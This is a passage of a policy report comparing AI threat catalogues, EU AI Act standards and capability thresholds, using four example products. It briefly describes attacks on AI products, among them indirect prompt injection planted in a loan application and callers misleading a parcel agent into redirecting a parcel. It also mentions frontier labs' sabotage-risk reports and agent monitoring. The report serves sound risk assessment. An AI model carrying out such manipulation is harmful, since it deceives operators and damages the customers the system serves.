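NIST is also preparing advice on protection, which it organises by use case. Its publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for any computer system, such as limits on access and records of who did what. An overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five:

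- adapting and using a generative assistant or LLM
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

(The project used to be called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the bank's old regression scorecard, if NIST still counts logistic regression as predictive, is now a candidate for the "Predictive SI" overlay.)

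The first two of the five use cases are defined by technique (generative or predictive), the next two by the number of agents in the deployment, and the last by the organisation's role. The bank adapts a generative model to make predictions, so it needs both the generative and the predictive overlays, and the hospital probably does too.

This overlap is easier to manage than a choice between two lists of threats. According to NIST, organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them, and two overlays will probably share many controls because each starts from the same general catalogue. But a team still has to know that it needs both, and the hospital could easily stop at one after labelling its system a "generative assistant".

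NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project's page had only the annotated outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) circulated in January. The outline is written for organisations that already have SP 800-53's standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, so a small hospital without those controls would have to put them in place first.

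| Catalogue | Sorts first by | What the X-ray tool's team would use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Predictive or generative AI | Both lists, though one looks sufficient |
| NIST overlays (planned) | Use case, by a mix of properties | The generative and predictive overlays |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's tactic | The whole matrix |
| OWASP LLM list | Whether an LLM powers the application | All ten entries |
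| OWASP agent list | Whether the system plans and acts | Nothing, until the tool can act by itself |

### Threats to the four products

The fourth property in NIST's catalogue, what an attacker can control, offers a better way to narrow the list than the type of system. An attack that depends on tampering with outside documents is irrelevant to a product that reads none. A team could take all 23 entries and ask who could get the necessary access. Doing this for the four products gives results like these, which are examples and not a full assessment:

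| Product | Who can reach the model | Relevant entries from the predictive list only | Relevant entries from the generative list only | OWASP agent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit scorer | Applicants, through what they submit | Evasion | Indirect prompt injection | No |
| Hospital X-ray tool | Staff, and anyone who can alter stored scans | Evasion, reconstruction of patient data | Data extraction | No |
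| Parcel telephone agent | Any caller | Energy-latency | Prompt injection, compromising connected resources | Yes |
| General chat assistant | Anyone | Model extraction, evasion | Prompt injection (including for misuse), prompt extraction | If it can act for users |

Every product needs entries from both lists. The bank is the clearest example. A loan applicant might adjust the figures in an application until the model gives a better score, which is evasion, or include text that the model treats as an instruction, which is indirect prompt injection. In both cases the applicant wants the loan and uses the same form, but NIST describes the attacks in different chapters.

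The same access can also matter more in one product than another, even when both have the technique label "generative". A caller who misleads the parcel agent may be able to redirect somebody else's parcel, while a user who misleads a chat assistant without tools gets only a bad answer.

### The cost of checking everything

Applying every list to every system is the safe approach, and it takes little time. A team that already uses NIST's generative list would add ten entries, and a team that uses the predictive list would add eight. ATLAS is much longer, but many of its attacks are also on the other lists, and OWASP now publishes a crosswalk from its guidance to other security frameworks. The engineer with the bearing model would waste perhaps an hour on prompt injection and other entries that don't apply.

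The controls also overlap. In a 2025 set of slides, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software, and notes that many organisations may already have them. Restricting who can change files, for instance, protects the hospital against both altered scans and tampering with its fine-tuning data.

Testing takes more work, because somebody has to try each attack on the actual product. Vassilev and colleagues say the field lacks reliable benchmarks, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. But a useful test doesn't have to be elaborate. In one study they describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector. The attackers had used fairly simple methods rather than the mathematical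 techniques common in the research literature.

Defending against every threat isn't always safe, because some defences make the product worse. Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a model that resists attack better may also treat groups of people less fairly. The hospital could get slightly worse readings of every patient's scan in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. Only the model's developer could carry out the training at full scale, and doing so would also change the model for the bank, the parcel company and the public.

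*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook risks or reduce security to ticking boxes. A common catalogue gives them the vocabulary, but a list of 101 techniques can also become a box-ticking exercise. Rankings like OWASP's help teams decide where to start, although a ranking checked against past incidents will favour attacks on products that are already common and whose owners notice when something goes wrong. An altered scan that leads to a wrong reading, for example, might be mistaken for an ordinary error by the model.

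A sensible team would therefore read all the entries, test the attacks that somebody has enough access to attempt, and choose defences one at a time. The hospital's cheapest protections against evasion are outside the model. It can control who can alter stored images, and it can have the radiologist look at each scan before reading the draft. If the hospital later lets the tool clear normal scans without a radiologist, evasion becomes a much more serious threat, even though the model and the catalogues haven't changed.

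## Matching technical standards to models that cross every category

Threat catalogues and technical standards are both voluntary. Following a threat catalogue earns a hospital no legal credit, but in the EU a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company whose product fits no such standard has to prove compliance some other way. Like NIST, the committees that write AI standards have divided much of the work by technique and modality.

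### From a legal requirement to a standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as the hospital's X-ray tool, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not specify figures or tests. The Commission asks standards bodies to supply such detail, and for the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

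The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21 drafts one or more standards for each area and sends them to the members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished text. According to the Commission, its officials then review the text and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submit it for citation in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

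Two parts of the document determine who benefits. The scope clause, near the beginning, describes which systems or organisations the standard covers. Annex Z, at the end, links each clause to the legal requirement it supports. Write Z(k) for the set of requirements that a standard k covers. For a system s, the presumption extends to

Z(k₁) ∪ Z(k₂) ∪ …

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the cited standards that have s in their scope and that the provider follows. For any requirement outside this union, the provider needs other evidence. The European Commission also told the committees that a standard which works only together with another one may not claim to cover the other's requirements, so a standard on images can't take credit for testing text.

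Only the last of these steps has any legal effect, and JTC 21 has been slow to reach it. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and later set a deadline of 31 August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for amending the Act in July.

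Even this first citation may have less effect than it appears to. The Commission's request describes the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but EN 18286 supports Article 17, so the presumption's reach is debatable.

### Scope clauses that name a technique or a kind of data

The international bodies ISO and IEC also write AI standards, some of which Europe adopts. Two of them are the foundation for much of the rest. ISO/IEC 22989 sets out vocabulary and concepts for AI in general, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022*. ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of "a generic AI system using ML technology", according to the scope quoted in StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 23053:2022*. Its scope is defined by technique, so it covers the spam filter and all four products but not an expert system that doesn't learn. This does little harm, because the standard is a framework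 for describing systems and doesn't include a test that products have to pass.

Both standards date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and ISO and IEC are adding an amendment on generative AI to each. Voting on the drafts closed in November 2025. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* give March 2027 as the expected European publication date for both amendments.

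The draft vocabulary in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* adds the terms "generative AI system", "large language model" and "foundation model". It defines a foundation model as one that suits, or readily adapts to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". The protein model ESM3 would easily meet this definition because breadth within a single field is enough. A model could therefore be a foundation model under the ISO vocabulary but fall outside the EU's category of general-purpose models.

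Scope matters most in the accuracy standards, where JTC 21 has divided the work by modality. It has one draft for computer vision, prEN 18281 ("prEN" marks a European draft), and works with ISO and IEC on another for language, ISO/IEC 23282. The scope clause of prEN 18281 begins with "the evaluation of computer vision systems, in the sense of measuring the quality" of their results. The scope in StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI* begins with the same sentence, except that "natural language processing" replaces "computer vision". A third document, ISO/IEC 4213, covers tasks such as classification and regression for any type of data.

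Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed all three standards as under development in July, but a 2022 specification on classification is already in use. iTeh Standards gives 3 March 2027 as the publication date for the vision standard. The Commission's request expires three days earlier, so the Commission may have to extend it.

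The drafters had a good reason to separate images from text. prEN 18281 explains that detection succeeds when it finds what is in a picture and where, while generation succeeds when it produces realistic and varied images, so a single measure for both would mislead. The draft also organises its content by task within its modality, which makes it more useful than its title suggests.

However, the European Commission defines accuracy for these standards by intended purpose, as the system's ability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". For a tool that only finds tumours in scans, testing against a vision standard is the same as testing the designed task, but the hospital's tool has a task that falls half under one standard and half under the other.

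### Testing the hospital tool

Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool wants to show that it is accurate, and that all the drafts are final and cited. These are the candidates:

| Draft | What it could measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281 (vision) | Recognising, locating or outlining things in an image | The wording of the report |
| ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | The quality of the text | Whether the text is true of this scan, unless the evaluators check |
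| ISO/IEC 4213 (classification) | Yes/no findings, once somebody has extracted them from the report | Everything else in the report |
| IEC 63524 (lung images) | Detection, measurement, classification and triage | Other organs, and apparently the drafted report |

Many of the vision draft's measures compare the region a system marked with the region an expert marked, so they can't be applied to the hospital's tool, which marks no regions. One such measure is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which equals 1 if the regions A and B match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

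The provider could instead treat each report as a set of yes/no findings and calculate precision P (the share of reported findings that are real), recall R (the share of real findings that it reported) and their combination

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

To do this, somebody has to turn sentences such as "cannot exclude a small effusion" into a yes or a no, which loses information and introduces new errors.

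The language draft has the opposite problem. DIN's contents list for ISO/IEC 23282 (2026), from the German standards organisation, includes ROUGE-1, which scores a text by the words it shares with a reference text. The same F1 formula works, with words in place of findings. Say the radiologist's reference reads "No sign of a collapsed lung on the left side", which has ten words. Here are two possible drafts:

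| The tool's draft | P | R | F1 | Medically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sign of a collapsed lung on the left side" | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 | Wrong |
| "Left lung fully expanded" | 2/4 | 2/10 | 0.29 | Right |

The dangerous draft gets the much better score. Word counts are crude, and the contents list of ISO/IEC 23282 also includes measures that compare meaning, criteria for classifying errors and a section on evaluation by people. A radiologist who reads each draft alongside the scan would catch the missing "no" immediately, but a provider that chose only automated measures would have no way to check the text against the image.

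Passing both standards separately isn't enough either. If most patients in a set of test scans were healthy, a model that ignored the images and always wrote the usual normal report would do well on the text measures, and those measures alone would not show why.

The vision committee has recognized the problem. prEN 18281 states that evaluators typically combine its methods with those for language when a system is multimodal, or when it contains both vision and language "components". The hospital's tool runs on a single network, so the second case doesn't apply to it. For multimodal systems, the draft describes a category called semantic evaluation, with image captioning and answering questions about pictures as examples. A companion draft, prEN 18288, lists and defines vision tasks, and includes both examples in a group of "multi-modal tasks". But the part of prEN 18281 that assigns measures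 to tasks has no entry for these or any other task that turns an image into text.

One extra clause could fill much of this gap, and members can ask for it at the enquiry. The first edition might not include it, though. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the work, under which a draft that gets a positive response at the enquiry can skip its final vote. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version.

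The lung standard sorts software by medical purpose. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a set of test methods for software that analyses chest X-rays, CT and MRI images. It fits the hospital's work better than either general draft, but it covers only part of the body. Specialists would have to write separate standards for broken wrists and brain scans, even though the tool handles all three with one model.

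### Where the model ends

All the accuracy drafts refer to systems, but the AI Act also sets requirements for models. Which standards could apply to the developer, and which to the hospital's supplier, depends on where the model stops and the system starts, and the definitions do little to clarify this.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues systematically collected definitions of both terms. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers about particular fields such as medicine, they screened 896 records and kept 37 studies. They also searched by hand through more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations.

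They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some appearing twice because the two searches overlapped. Most definitions in regulations and standards trace back to a few sources, above all a 2019 paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The official definitions therefore resemble each other and share the same ambiguities, some of which the OECD's later changes made worse.

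"Model" is the less clearly defined term, only in small part because it has fewer definitions. Many of the definitions rely on other terms. The draft ISO vocabulary defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", which doesn't specify what belongs to a model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining an AI model. The remaining definitions differ on what a model is. Some treat it as the product of training, meaning the weights and the structure of the network. Others treat it as a representation of something in the world, as a climate model represents the climate. Sun and colleagues point out that a large language model is not obviously a model *of* anything.

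One proposed definition counts only the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and the other components as part of the system. The bank's prompt would then belong to the system, while the hospital's fine-tuning would change the model. The hospital's case doesn't match how the EU allocates duties, because ordinary fine-tuning uses too little compute to make the hospital the provider of a modified model.

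Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the service built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, over obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over personal data in the training set. It lifted the block after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, though the model may still have contained the data.

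### No harmonised standard for general-purpose models

Article 40 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request standards for the duties on general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems, but the 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for models because it wants to try out its code of practice first. No harmonised standard for these models existed in August 2026, and the citation of EN 18286 in October did not change that, because that standard is for providers of high-risk systems.

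Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies to models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that neither signs the code nor follows such a standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

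The code therefore has a legal effect, but a weaker one than a standard. If the developer of the model under the four products could follow a cited standard, the law would presume that it met the duties the standard covers, and an official who disagreed would have to show why. With the code, the developer offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides whether the duty has been met. The difference may be small in practice because the Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, although that promise does not bind a court.

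Waiting to write a technical standard for models is defensible. Almost three and a half years passed between the first request for standards and the first citation, and a standard written in 2023 would have described models that hardly anyone now uses. The code is also easier to revise than a standard. But developers who sign the code have considerable freedom to choose their own tests, so knowing that both developers signed does little to help a customer compare two models.

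The code would not help the hospital test its tool in any case. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that all of the code's safety measures apply to models, not systems. Supporters see this as a strength, because a developer is unlikely to build a different model for each market and may end up applying the code worldwide. But a developer that signs the code can carry out every measure without checking whether its model leaves the word "no" out of a radiology report.

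### Standards for the organisation

Some standards avoid the problem because they apply to organisations rather than their software. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how any organisation that develops or uses AI should manage it, with policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Auditors can certify organisations against it. EN 18286 does something similar for providers under the AI Act. According to StandICT.eu, it is mainly for organisations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector.

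These standards apply to the provider, whatever the system's classification c(s). The same management standard still applies if the bank's supplier adds photographs of payslips, replaces the model or drops the written explanation, and inspectors don't have to decide whether the product is computer vision.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the EU has not cited that standard. The European Commission told the European standards committees not to base harmonised standards on international ones unless these are compatible with the Act's purposes and definitions, and JTC 21 wrote a separate document for quality management.

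EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced with the sentence "This standard changes everything," gives providers a practical structure for documentation and for controlling a product through its life. As a management standard, it doesn't test the product itself. It can require the X-ray tool's provider to have a testing procedure, record the results and act on bad ones, but it can't specify what share of collapsed lungs the tool must find or which measure to use. A careful company could follow every clause and still sell a poor tool if its procedure relied on word counts like those in the table above. To choose a better measure, the company has to consult the technical standards, which are divided by modality.

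### The standards for the four products

The table assumes that JTC 21 finishes the drafts with their current scope. Only the first two products are high-risk, so only their providers could use a presumption of conformity based on the 2025 request.

| Product | Management standard with legal effect | Technical drafts that fit | What none of them tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit scorer | EN 18286 | Classification, language | Whether the explanation gives the real reasons for the score |
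| Hospital X-ray tool | EN 18286 | Vision, language, classification, lung images | Whether the report is true of the scan |
| Parcel telephone agent | None needed | Language, including speech | Whether the agent moved the right parcel |
| General chat assistant | None needed | Nearly all of them | Most of what people ask it to do |

The telephone agent is the best served of the four. DIN's contents list includes word error rate, which measures mistakes in transcribing speech, and sections on recognising what a user wants and extracting details, such as a parcel number, from a sentence. The parcel company can check the remaining part, the agent's action, against its own delivery records without any standard.

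The draft vision standard is irrelevant to the credit scorer until the product starts reading photographs of payslips. After that change, a provider that relied only on the classification and language standards would have no presumption of conformity for the part that reads photographs, even though the score, the loan officer and the legal requirement would be the same. The provider would have to notice this gap itself, because the classification standard would still apply and nothing in it refers to the vision tests.

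Adding more standards doesn't help with the chat assistant. Accuracy in the Commission's sense is about the task a system was designed for, and the developer didn't design the assistant for any one task. The developer could run every test in all the drafts and report hundreds of scores without establishing the assistant's accuracy in that sense.

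## Sorting by measured capability

Capability-based classification sorts AI by its results on tests of broad abilities that many tasks need, such as reasoning with numbers or understanding a text. The sorting doesn't depend on the developer's method or the kinds of data the model handles. Evaluators can test the chat assistant's model this way even though nobody designed the assistant for a single task.

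A model's capability category depends only on its test scores. Adding payslip photographs to the bank's product changes the product's technique label but not the model's scores, so the model's category stays the same.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model mostly by ability, but the Commission identifies one by its training compute and its output. To apply the definition directly, officials would have to choose which abilities count, measure them and decide how well a model must perform.

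### Four abilities out of fourteen

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, proposes a way to sort models by measured capability. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

They treat generality as competence across several areas of thinking, which they call cognitive domains. Their model is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many psychologists use to organise human abilities. It puts general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it and more than seventy narrow ones below those. An earlier group of researchers had adapted the theory to AI and arrived at fourteen abilities, including memory, planning, navigation, visual processing and social interaction. Burden and colleagues keep four:

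| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Attention and search | Focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | Extracting meaning from language or other representations, and expressing ideas |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Working with quantities and rules to infer something new |

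Testing four abilities instead of fourteen costs developers less. Burden and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't need all fourteen to be general-purpose, since many demanding tasks, for example, involve no physical movement. They concede that others could defend a different set of four.

Before any testing, they exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions can be written, spoken or given as examples. This step would probably remove several models that the Commission has to exclude by judgement, such as one that only transcribes speech.

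Testers then question the model in a modality its developer built it for. They can ask a chat model a common-sense question in writing and ask a voice assistant the same question aloud. A model that handles several modalities needs to be competent in only one of them to count as competent in the whole domain. So the model behind the four products could qualify on text alone, and adding video later would not change that.

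The rule is limited because a model with very restricted output can't demonstrate much. A model that outputs a single bit, for example, could not demonstrate logical reasoning outside a multiple-choice test. Image generators are harder to classify. The Commission's criterion explicitly covers text-to-image models, but it is difficult to see how a model that only generates images would demonstrate quantitative reasoning, so the two methods could easily classify it differently.

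### From test questions to an ability score

The simplest measure would be a model's average score on some well-known benchmarks. Burden and colleagues reject it because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a model can get right by guessing. They recommend a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which grades the questions before it grades the model:

1. A language model reads each question and uses a written rubric to grade how much the question demands of each domain. The ADeLe collection has more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and human reviewers have checked the automatic grading.
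2. The model under test answers the questions. One pass is enough to measure every domain.
3. For each domain and each level of demand, the tester calculates the share of questions that the model answered correctly. The tester leaves out questions that demand a higher level of any other domain.
4. The model's ability in a domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The third step matters because most questions need several abilities. If a question needs a little searching and a lot of mathematics, a wrong answer is probably due to a mathematical error, so it shouldn't lower the score for search.

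Write P(l) for the share of correct answers at demand level l. The ability a is then the level at which P(a) = 0.5. Suppose a model gets these results in one domain (the numbers are made up):

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 97% | 90% | 74% | 50% | 22% |

Its ability is 4. Psychologists have defined ability in this way since the 1930s.

An evaluator can also use the answers to train a separate program that predicts whether the model will get a new question right, given that question's demands. According to Burden and colleagues, such predictors routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or more. This means that if you take one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time.

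The meaning of the levels in human terms is less settled. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating them so that only one person in 10ˡ can do a task at level l, which is one in a thousand at level 3. Confirming that a task belongs at level 5 would then require testing about 100,000 people, so the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting people likely to succeed. The result would also depend on whom the testers recruited, because graduates and the general public would set different baselines.

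This calibration is still a proposal, and the trial described below used the existing scale. Burden and colleagues call level 3.0 on that scale "intermediate" and 4.5 "well above average". Those descriptions don't fit the proposed meaning, under which only 1 person in 1,000 would succeed at a level 3 task. Until someone calibrates the scale, a score of 3 or 4 gives little guidance on whether a model performs "competently", the word used in the law.

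### Turning four scores into one answer

The law needs a yes or a no, so someone has to combine the four scores. One way is to average them and compare the result with a threshold. The choice of average matters if the scores are uneven. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 4 and 1:

| Average | Calculation | Result | General-purpose at a threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 | 3.25 | Yes |
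| Geometric | (4 × 4 × 4 × 1)^(1/4) | 2.83 | No |
| Harmonic | 4 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) | 2.29 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets the three strong domains make up for the weak one. The other two means penalise a low score, the harmonic mean most heavily.

Another way is to count the domains in which the model reaches the threshold. The model above would pass a rule that requires three of the four domains but fail one that requires all four. Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one possible rule, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses.

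Neither approach shows which domain is weak. A model that reads, searches and learns well but can't calculate could still run many products, especially with a calculator attached. If its low score were in comprehension instead, it would be useless for most of them, but its average and count would be the same.

Burden and colleagues tried these rules on fifteen language models from three families, ranging from an early OpenAI model, Babbage-002, with an arithmetic mean of 0.57, to OpenAI's o1, with 5.33. The numbers of models that qualified, counted from their table of scores, were as follows:

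| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averaging method made no difference at any of these thresholds. The arithmetic and harmonic means were within 0.14 of each other for every model, and Burden and colleagues favour the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest. The choice of threshold made a large difference. They also found that changing the number of domains a model must pass can change the result for several models whose scores are close together.

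The agreement between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks. All fifteen models in the sample are language models with fairly even scores, and the choice of average matters only for models with uneven scores, which tend to be the specialised ones that people argue about. The sample includes nothing like the protein model ESM3.

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 fits what regulators expect and matches experts' intuitions. They give OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include, but their table scores GPT-4o at 3.90. A 14-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scores 4.13 and would pass. Few people would call the smaller model general-purpose but not GPT-4o, so 3.5 looks like the better threshold on these data.

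The small model's score also shows an advantage of testing over compute thresholds, because a test measures what a distilled model can do no matter how little compute its developer used to train it.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people rather than define which models a law covers. The OECD released them as a beta version in June 2025, after five years of work by more than 50 experts. They describe nine abilities, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving search results, and level 5 describes AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

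Some abilities have many tests and others have almost none. Where tests were missing, as for creativity and social interaction, experts relied on other available evidence and their own judgement, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*.

The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the state of the art in November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Leading systems at the time |
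|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and related generative AI |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess and other games by playing itself |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based (symbolic) programs, for example for planning deliveries |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and social robots, with different strengths |
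| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

These scales can compare a rule-based planner with a language model, which a list of techniques can't usefully do. Unexpectedly, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts symbolic programs at level 2 for problem solving and language models at level 1, because the language models were brittle and made things up.

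But no single system had all nine ratings in the table. Each row gives the best result from any kind of AI, so the table rates the field as a whole, and a regulator couldn't use it to classify a particular model. The OECD also gives two standards for reaching a level. One chapter requires AI to reliably show "most aspects" of the level, and another requires all of them. Language models got a 3 for language although they still invented facts and struggled with analytical reasoning, so the experts must have used the looser standard, since the stricter one would have given the models a 2.

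The ratings are now badly out of date. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators current as one of two priorities for the year. As of June 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page showed no new ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The OECD's experts considered only an early preview of the reasoning models and left the later ones for the next edition.

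### Comparing AI with jobs

The OECD's second priority was to connect the scales to work. The method gives each job a required level on every scale and compares it with the level AI has reached. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates this with one of a teacher's tasks, adapting lessons to pupils' needs. Its tentative estimate is that the task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. With AI at levels 3, 2 and 2, the gaps are

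5 − 3 = 2, 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 2 = 2.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) extends the comparison to whole occupations and combines the gaps in an index. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). Billing clerks and data entry workers score at or near zero, meaning AI already has about the abilities their work requires. Office and administrative jobs average 0.8, production jobs 2.0, and legal and teaching jobs 5.8. Community and social service jobs have the largest gap, at 6.4.

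If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, computing, business and finance jobs would also become highly exposed. The measure probably treats AI as of November 2024 as "current", because the OECD hadn't published newer ratings, so some of this change may already have happened.

A small gap doesn't mean jobs will disappear. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the index measures potential exposure, and that costs, regulation and employers' choices will affect the outcome. In the InvestmentNews article, the economist Jeffrey Roach gives diagnostic imaging as an example. Imaging centres have been hiring because cheaper scans brought in more patients, although many people expected AI to reduce their staff.

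### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Companies that build the most advanced models test them for a narrower set of abilities, those that could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new ways.

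As in a law, the category determines which requirements apply. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, a model that reaches High in biology needs stronger security and, if OpenAI releases it, safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the stronger security. A model can be High in one area and below the threshold in another, but each area has its own requirements, so nobody has to decide which category takes priority.

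*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how the company applied the top threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models High, but Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in tests that the company could not rule out that it was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of everything the model did as an agent.

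OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, though it did not claim that Astra had reached it. Under the framework for the Joint Research Centre, by contrast, a model counts as general-purpose only once tests show that it is. The difference makes sense because a company that wrongly clears a dangerous model could contribute to a serious attack, whereas if a regulator wrongly leaves out a general-purpose model, some documentation goes missing.

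Google DeepMind (2025) uses critical capability levels in a similar way. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels below them. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the tracked levels prompt an assessment and proportionate precautions once a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic was early to adopt such a policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version paired capability levels with safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. These policies later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

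The thresholds have become harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, which now includes regular reports on the risks from all its deployed models.

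Anthropic's new policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. In May it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

In principle, thresholds like these would suit ESM3 better than the EU's category does, because they don't depend on generality. But each company's policy is voluntary and covers only its own models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and ESM3's developer is not among them.

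### Scores that depend on tools and prompts

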